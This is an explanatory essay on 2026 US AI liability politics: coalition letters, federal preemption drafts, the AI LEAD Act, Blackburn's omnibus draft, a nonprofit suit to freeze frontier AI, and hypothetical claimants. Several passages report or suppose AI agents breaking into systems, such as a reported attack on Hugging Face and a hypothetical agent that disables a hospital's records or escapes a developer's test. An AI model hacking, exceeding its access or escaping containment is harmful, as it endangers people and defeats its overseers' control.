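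The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give, but the gaps are too large for that to matter. The wording is a bigger problem. A voter who wanted both negligence liability and strict safety standards couldn't choose that combination, so the 72% figure doesn't show that the public prefers strict liability to negligence. The individual questions didn't mention drawbacks such as higher prices or slower progress, and mentioning them would probably have lowered agreement. The published results also include no question about copyright or compensation for lost jobs. The poll is decent evidence that voters of both parties dislike the idea of AI companies escaping responsibility, but weak evidence that they support any particular bill.

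### A letter about workers

In spring 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, organised a letter to Congress with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The letter initially had 40 signatories, including the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors and Encode. The Future of Life Institute signed after Congress received it.

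All three groups were represented again, but the subject was mainly how employers use AI. The signatories wanted federal worker protections that states could exceed. They did not ask for developer liability, and catastrophic risk was not among their main concerns.

The two 2026 texts look like an exchange of support. In the Declaration, unions endorsed limits on superintelligence that have little to do with their daily work, and in this letter, catastrophic-risk advocates endorsed workplace rules that would not prevent a catastrophe. The advocates also had a direct interest in the part about preemption, because the Future of Life Institute wrote its liability bills for state legislatures. Federal preemption could make those bills useless before any state passed them.

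### The Great American AI Act

That danger became more concrete on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models.

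In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. They would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. Violations could bring regulatory penalties of up to $1 million a day, but these would not compensate the victims of an accident.

The case for one national rule is strongest for model development. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so it can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas. If states set conflicting rules, the strictest might in practice govern the whole country, and smaller developers would struggle with the legal costs. Federal officials may also be better placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Obernolte argued that a clear federal framework would protect Americans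 and keep the country ahead in AI. Trahan stressed that states would still handle discrimination, deception and consumer harm, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*. Senator Blackburn's draft also includes preemption.

More than 100 organisations replied in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of June 18, that development and deployment can't be separated in practice. If a state forbids a chatbot to help anyone build a bioweapon, the developer will have to train the chatbot differently to comply, and can then call the rule a regulation of development. The signatories also thought the threat of litigation would discourage states with small budgets from enforcing even valid laws. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," they wrote. They pointed out that states had passed few AI regulations and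 had deliberately kept them consistent, so the conflicts the sponsors feared had not appeared.

The draft would have hurt creators most directly. A document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013, California's law on training data, among the laws the draft would preempt. The Songwriters Guild of America, the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists signed the letter, as did several large unions and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

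Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, opposed the draft separately. MacKenzie reported in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the group had worked with Public Citizen, Encode and others to gather thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, also asked Congress to remove the preemption.

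The effect on ordinary lawsuits would depend on the wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient, and the Supreme Court rejected his family's negligence and strict-liability claims because Congress had barred state "requirements" for such devices. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat motor that had no propeller guard. The boating statute barred only a state "law or regulation", which the Court held did not cover judge-made tort law. The Trahan-Obernolte wording seems closer to the boating statute, so the man with the oxygen concentrator could probably still sue for negligence.

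A state version of the ARCH Act would be much more vulnerable. It would declare the development and training of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so it would be hard to describe as anything but a law about development. But the sponsors' argument for uniformity doesn't really justify blocking it, because a liability statute makes a developer pay for harm without regulating how it trains models. Carmakers already sell the same cars in all 50 states, even though each state has its own tort law.

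Organisations from all three groups opposed preemption, but few signed all three of the year's joint texts:

| Organisation | Declaration | Letter on workers | Letter against the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | No | No |
| Writers Guild of America West | No | Yes | Yes |
| National Association of Voice Actors | No | Yes | Yes |
| AFL-CIO | Through its Tech Institute | Yes | No |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
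| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A group may agree with a document it didn't sign. Encode, for example, was already campaigning against the draft, and SAG-AFTRA had opposed preemption the year before. But only the Declaration demands developer liability, and the Writers Guild of America West and the voice actors' association did not sign it.

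By October, Trahan had released her own liability draft, the CLAIM Act. Axios had predicted that a Democratic framework would probably replace her compromise with Obernolte if Democrats won back the House, which they did in November.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. All but the Irreplaceable Education Fund signed the Declaration. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also signed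 the Declaration. No union or creators' organisation is a plaintiff.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) identifies five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems develop better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
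- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also allege public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on both past incidents and the threat of future harm.

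A private plaintiff can sue under the statute only if it has lost money or property. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the non-profits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss when it let a doctors' association sue Aetna, because the association had spent staff time opposing one of the insurer's policies. The non-profits therefore have a reasonable chance of meeting this first requirement, although none of them was hacked.

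The order the nonprofits want is a much bigger obstacle. It would forbid the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of the suit, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). A judge would need a way to measure capability and would be deciding for a whole industry. California courts can decline to act under this statute when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy. The order would also go further than the Declaration, whose signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence, not on every more capable model.

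Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' leaders. The complaint quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cites warnings from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk. These statements are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but they don't establish that building the models is unlawful, which is harder to prove.

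The statute doesn't offer private plaintiffs damages, so the suit would compensate nobody. That has one advantage for catastrophic-risk advocates, because unlike authors who win an order to delete a model, these plaintiffs mainly want to slow development and have no damages claim to settle.

The state's own suit against OpenAI relies on the same statute but a narrower theory. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack on Hugging Face as entirely foreseeable, on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is close to an ordinary accusation of carelessness. A judge who accepted it could order OpenAI to improve its testing without deciding whether anyone should build a more capable model.

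## Bills backed by more than one group

Two proposals in Congress would make AI developers liable for many kinds of harm. One organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risk supported the first, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, but no union or creators' body did. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn put the Act's main provisions into a much larger draft, which creators' organisations supported, though mostly because of its other provisions.

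### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in late September, after three parents testified at a Senate hearing that chatbots had harmed their children. The bill would classify AI systems as products. Its definition of an AI system has no minimum size and covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so it could include a bank's credit-scoring formula as well as a frontier model.

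A claimant could win on any of four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system (an express warranty), and the system didn't live up to it.
- It sold or distributed the system in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous.

On the last ground, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The drafting leaves it unclear how much this adds. A claimant who alleges careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For the strict ground, the bill neither states that requirement nor defines a defective condition. A claimant could argue that she doesn't need to name a safer design, but the developer would reply that courts have long used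 alternative designs to decide what is defective. If courts agreed with the developer, the strict ground would add little in the cases that worry catastrophic-risk advocates most, where nobody knows of a safer design.

Other provisions would make a defect easier to prove. A claimant would not have to show an alternative design if the developer's own design was "manifestly unreasonable". A jury could sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, as when a television bursts into flames. "Design" includes the choice of training data and any skills the system develops unexpectedly, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it never designed its model to hack.

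If a system broke a safety law, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Obeying the law would count only as evidence in the developer's favour. Bexis (2025), who writes a blog for lawyers defending drug and device makers, calls this rule biased and notes that the new European directive only presumes a defect when a product breaks a safety law. The rule is lopsided, but American courts often treat safety regulations as a minimum.

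The bill covers emotional distress, damage to reputation and financial loss, as well as physical injury and property damage. This would remove much of the obstacle that the pure economic loss rule creates, so a taxi driver who couldn't work during a blackout could claim his lost fares. Bexis objects to these additions. Judge Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability also applies to them, since one defective model could cost millions of people a day's pay and the bill sets no limit. However, the harm must come from the use of an AI system, so the bill wouldn't cover copying pictures for training.

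### Claimants, deployers and contracts

The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could all sue in federal court, but companies probably couldn't. The bill's section headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but its list of who may sue omits businesses, and in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. On that reading, Hugging Face would have no claim over the agents that broke into its systems. In the earlier blackout example, the developer might owe people for lost wages but not companies for lost sales. A union couldn't sue in its own name either, though it could under the No Robot Bosses Act.

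A deployer that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. Using the system as its developer intended would not make the deployer liable in this way. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer might have to pay in its place. Suppose a clinic uses a scheduling agent from a start-up that later goes bankrupt, and the agent cancels a patient's urgent scan. If the agent was defective, the clinic could owe full damages even though it did nothing wrong, and it would recover little from the start-up.

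That is harsh on the clinic, and the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would exempt most deployers. But the rule would give every deployer a reason to check that its supplier was insured or rich enough to pay, which is part of the purpose of compulsory insurance. The rule would also push deployers towards the largest developers.

Under the bill, developers couldn't use contracts or terms of service to waive a claimant's rights, keep her out of court or unreasonably limit their own liability. She would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a child, that period wouldn't start until age 18. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could pass stronger protections.

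The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the claimant sued afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, says this could raise due-process problems. In 1976 the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay for miners' past lung disease, but in 1998 it struck down a scheme that charged a company for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier.

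*Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists 12 endorsers. Most are parents' and child-safety groups or organisations of lawyers who represent injured people, such as the American Association for Justice. Encode, which works on AI risks, is the only one that is also a catastrophic-risk advocate, but its statement was about ordinary product safety and compared AI with cars, toys and medicines. Bria AI, a company that makes image generators, endorsed the bill, but no artists' body did. Creators and unions had little reason to endorse it, because it would not restrict training on unlicensed work or make it wrongful to replace a worker with a system that works as intended.

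### What Blackburn's draft combines

On March 18, 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft of 291 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It has 17 titles, and several are earlier bills from both parties. These are the ones that matter most to the three groups:

| Part of the draft | Earlier bill | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Title II: quarterly reports on AI layoffs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Workers, through better data |
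| Title VI: federal testing of advanced AI before deployment | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | People exposed to a catastrophe |
| Title VII: developer liability for defective AI | AI LEAD Act | Injured people |
| Title XII: rights over digital copies of a voice or face | NO FAKES Act | Performers |
| Title XIII: subpoenas for training records | TRAIN Act | Copyright owners |
| Title XV: unlicensed training is not fair use | — | Copyright owners |

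The liability title of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is the AI LEAD Act with at most small changes. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary by Blackburn's office, describes the same four claims against developers and the same two ways for a deployer to become liable. The summary's wording nearly repeats the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary of the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports the same list of harms, the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and the same ban on waivers. The bills may differ on state law. The firm names only the two titles on protecting children as expressly letting states go further, whereas the AI LEAD Act expressly lets them go further on liability.

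Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, comes from a bill by Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). It would create a federal property right in a person's voice and appearance, which the person could license and their heirs could inherit. An actor could sue anyone who distributed a digital copy of her without her consent, and any platform that hosted the copy knowing it was unauthorised. Barnes & Thornburg put the maximum statutory damages at $750,000 per work containing the copy. SAG-AFTRA has campaigned for the act because performers' protection now depends heavily on which state they live in. The title would not apply to a developer that trained a model on an actor's films but never produced a copy of her.

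Title VI would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system until its developer had complied with an Energy Department programme that tests for dangers such as loss of control. A developer that refused to take part could be fined at least $1 million a day. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and require audits of AI systems for political bias.

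### What the supporters praised

*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), an April release from the senator's office, names 23 supporters of the bill. Ten represent creators or the companies that own and publish their work, including the Authors Guild, the Copyright Alliance and the Recording Industry Association of America. Four work on AI policy and AI risks: Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. The other nine are mostly conservative and child-safety organisations, and none of the 23 is a labour union.

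Creators' groups praised the provisions about creators. The Copyright Alliance especially applauded those on training, and the National Music Publishers' Association welcomed an end to "fake fair use arguments". The RIAA welcomed protection from voice clones and unlicensed training. It wrongly added that courts had already made clear that training requires a licence; judges had ruled for both sides. The Motion Picture Association, whose members hire the performers and screenwriters, thanked Blackburn for her commitment to intellectual property and innovation but did not endorse any particular provision.

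None of the ten mentioned the right to sue over defective AI. CreativeFuture, a coalition of film and television companies and workers, came closest when it praised "accountability for the foreseeable harms" of AI and social media. This phrase could refer to Title VII, but it could equally refer to the duty of care in Title I or the repeal of Section 230.

More surprisingly, the four AI policy groups didn't mention lawsuits either. The AI Policy Network's director praised the Energy Department's testing and the collection of data on loss of control. The Alliance for Secure AI called "model evaluation, accountability, and workforce impact" a good start for negotiations, and Encode praised Blackburn's attention to national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation talked about families, workers and public trust. Only one supporter, Enough Is Enough, which campaigns for children's safety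 online, expressly welcomed letting private individuals sue developers.

This fits how Blackburn presented the draft. Her first announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), placed liability under the protection of children, and job reports and federal testing under the protection of communities. Creators and catastrophic-risk advocates supported the same text, which contains a broad liability rule, but their statements are better evidence that each side accepted the other's provisions to get its own than that both wanted that rule.

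The unions' absence is harder to explain, because SAG-AFTRA backs two of the bills included in the draft, NO FAKES and TRAIN. A union might have disliked the audits for political bias or the president's name in the title, or Blackburn's office might not have asked for union support. The draft also does nothing for displaced workers beyond providing for statistics about them.

### What the supporters might have to give up

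Blackburn promoted the draft as a single national rulebook, which suggests that states would lose some of their rules. In January, National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) described an earlier outline as preempting certain state AI laws. Catastrophic-risk advocates would worry most about losing laws such as California's SB 53.

The official summary of the March draft lists no preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk. The draft's last title preserves "generally applicable law", which includes the common law, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. But SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, as would a state version of the ARCH Act, so it is hard to call either generally applicable. A developer could argue that such a law conflicts with the Energy Department's testing programme. The developer might well lose, since a company can usually obey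 both a federal testing rule and a state reporting rule, but the draft would leave the question to the courts.

Creators would make a clearer concession, because the NO FAKES title would preempt state claims over digital replicas, except those under existing laws and some laws on sexual or election-related material. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would presumably survive, but states would have trouble passing stronger protections for performers later.

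The larger risk for all the supporters was that Congress would keep the preemption and drop the rest. Blackburn called her draft a "starting point". Two days after she released it, the White House published a framework that called for broad preemption of state AI laws and a "light-touch" approach to regulation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, one of the draft's supporters, told The Daily Signal that House leaders would probably try to replace its substance with broad preemption and minimal standards for children's safety.

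### Objections

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the draft. The foundation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, makes its strongest argument about copyright. Today an output infringes only if it is substantially similar to a protected work. The draft would also treat an AI output as infringing if it "derives from" copyrighted works, without defining the phrase. Since every output of a language model derives from its training data in some sense, the foundation argues that the rule would make nearly every major model illegal. The rule could also hurt creators, because a songwriter who used an AI tool to sketch a melody might be infringing thousands of songs she had never heard.

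The foundation also warns that thieves could steal a model's weights from the Energy Department, which could demand them under Title VI. The department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and foreign hackers breached one of its nuclear weapons plants in July 2025. Catastrophic-risk advocates have reason to take this seriously, since they already worry about theft of dangerous models. Congress could reduce the risk by having officials test models on the developer's own computers.

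The foundation supports requiring foreign developers to appoint an American agent who can be served with a lawsuit, which would make it easier to sue the Chinese companies that Senator Ernst and others worry about. But it objects to a federal product liability claim, citing the Supreme Court's 1938 ruling in *Erie* that there is no federal general common law. *Erie* limits the law that federal judges may make, but Congress can still create claims by statute, as it did in 1908 when it let railway workers in interstate commerce sue their employers for negligence.

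In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank critical of heavy technology regulation, called the draft "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech". She has a point about its range, which runs from data centres' electricity bills to children's chatbots, but that range is also why the draft drew so many supporters.

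Civil-liberties groups had already criticised some of the component bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the NO FAKES Act because it expects platforms to remove lawful parody and commentary to avoid being sued. It has also documented abuse of an existing subpoena procedure that lets copyright owners unmask anonymous internet users without filing a lawsuit. The Foundation for American Innovation draws on that record to attack the TRAIN Act's subpoenas in Title XIII. Those subpoenas would expose companies' secrets more than private people's identities, so they are less troubling for free speech, but a court would need some way to stop groundless mass requests.

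### After the November elections

Neither proposal is likely to pass in its present form. The AI LEAD Act had four cosponsors (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent), and the American Institute of Physics' tracker shows no action after its introduction. It will lapse in January 2027, when Durbin retires from the Senate, though Hawley could reintroduce it.

Blackburn's draft seems never to have become a formal bill. Tennessee elected her governor in November by 45.5% to 43% (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, expects her to resign moments before her inauguration on January 16. Her draft would then lose its author, but the NO FAKES and TRAIN acts have other sponsors who could bring them back separately. Liability supporters also have Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, which Wu reported in October. If the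 parts of Blackburn's draft return as separate bills, creators and catastrophic-risk advocates will have less reason to support each other's bills.

The White House had asked Congress to pass a national AI law by the end of 2026, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. By September the Senate had several AI bills but no timetable for voting on them, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

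*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes separate talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were more powerful negotiators. They were considering a deal that would require frontier developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the federal government block unsafe releases, and preempt state AI laws. This could give catastrophic-risk advocates much of what they want from Washington while leaving creators out. The senators hadn't published the text, which would determine whether victims could sue over a breach. The election has disrupted these talks too. Minnesota elected Klobuchar governor, and Thune and Cruz will lose their leadership posts when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

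### An illustrator, a dispatcher and a patient

If Blackburn's draft became law, three people who blame AI for their losses would fare very differently under it.

| Claimant | What she or he must prove | What she or he could win |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrator whose pictures a developer used for training | She owns the copyright and the developer copied the pictures without permission | Damages for each picture, and possibly an injunction |
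| Dispatcher whose employer replaced her with AI | A defect, careless design or warning, or broken promise caused her to lose the job | Usually nothing |
| Patient injured when an AI agent disables a hospital | Whose agent it was, and that a defect or carelessness caused the injury | Damages for injury, distress and lost income, plus legal fees |

The illustrator would gain the most. Suppose a developer copied 40 pictures from her website. She could use Title XIII to obtain its training records and then sue for infringement, and Title XV would stop the developer from arguing that training was fair use. If she had registered each picture in time, statutory damages would ordinarily be at least $30,000 and could reach $1.2 million, or $6 million if the developer infringed wilfully. If she had published the pictures together as one book, a court might count them as one work, which would divide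 those figures by 40. If she had registered them too late, she could claim only her actual loss and the developer's profits from her pictures, which might be no more than a modest licence fee.

Her claim could also fail because of timing. The draft would take effect 180 days after enactment, and courts presume that a new law doesn't make earlier conduct unlawful unless Congress clearly says so. She would probably need to show that the developer copied her pictures after the law took effect. But under the "derives from" rule, she might be able to sue over new images from an older model, even if none of them closely resembled hers.

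The dispatcher worked for a trucking company that now uses a model to assign drivers to loads. Her lost wages count as harm because Title VII covers financial injury, but she has no defect to base a claim on. If the model assigns drivers competently, it isn't defective, and the company is using it as the developer intended. If the model works badly, her claim is still difficult, because the company let her go expecting the model to work. For the same reason, it wouldn't help her if the developer had broken a promise to the company about the model's accuracy. Under Title II, the company would have to count her in its quarterly report to the Labor Department, if the title covers it.

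She would have a much better case if faulty software had got her fired. For example, a monitoring system might record that she had sent a refrigerated load to the wrong city when a driver had misread the address, and her manager might dismiss her over it. She could sue the system's developer for lost wages and damage to her reputation, but she would still have to show that the error came from a defect or careless design.

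The patient's case would need the most evidence. In it, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and locks its medication records, and a nurse working from memory gives the patient ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. He must first find out whose model the agent ran on. He could then try to prove that the developer should have built the model differently, for example by stopping it from using stolen passwords. If the agent acted on its own, a jury might infer a defect from the break-in itself. That inference would be weaker if a criminal had directed the attack, but the developer could still be liable under the strict ground if such misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The developer would probably blame the nurse, and the patient could answer that mistakes like hers are what happens when a hospital loses its records.

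Title VI might help him in a way that neither the AI LEAD Act nor a testing law could alone. If the developer had deployed the model without going through the Energy Department's programme, and the court counted Title VI as a product safety law, the model would automatically be defective for the risks the programme addresses, and he would not have to argue about alternative designs. He would be worse off if the agent had escaped from a developer's internal test, because the strict liability ground requires a sale or distribution. Under the ARCH Act he could probably win without proving fault or a defect, since the attack disabled a hospital.

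If he won, he could recover his medical costs, lost income, damages for distress and legal fees. If the developer were bankrupt, his prospects would depend on who had been running the agent. If the hospital had been running it, the hospital might have to pay in the developer's place. He would probably be left with a malpractice claim over the nurse's mistake if a criminal had been running it.
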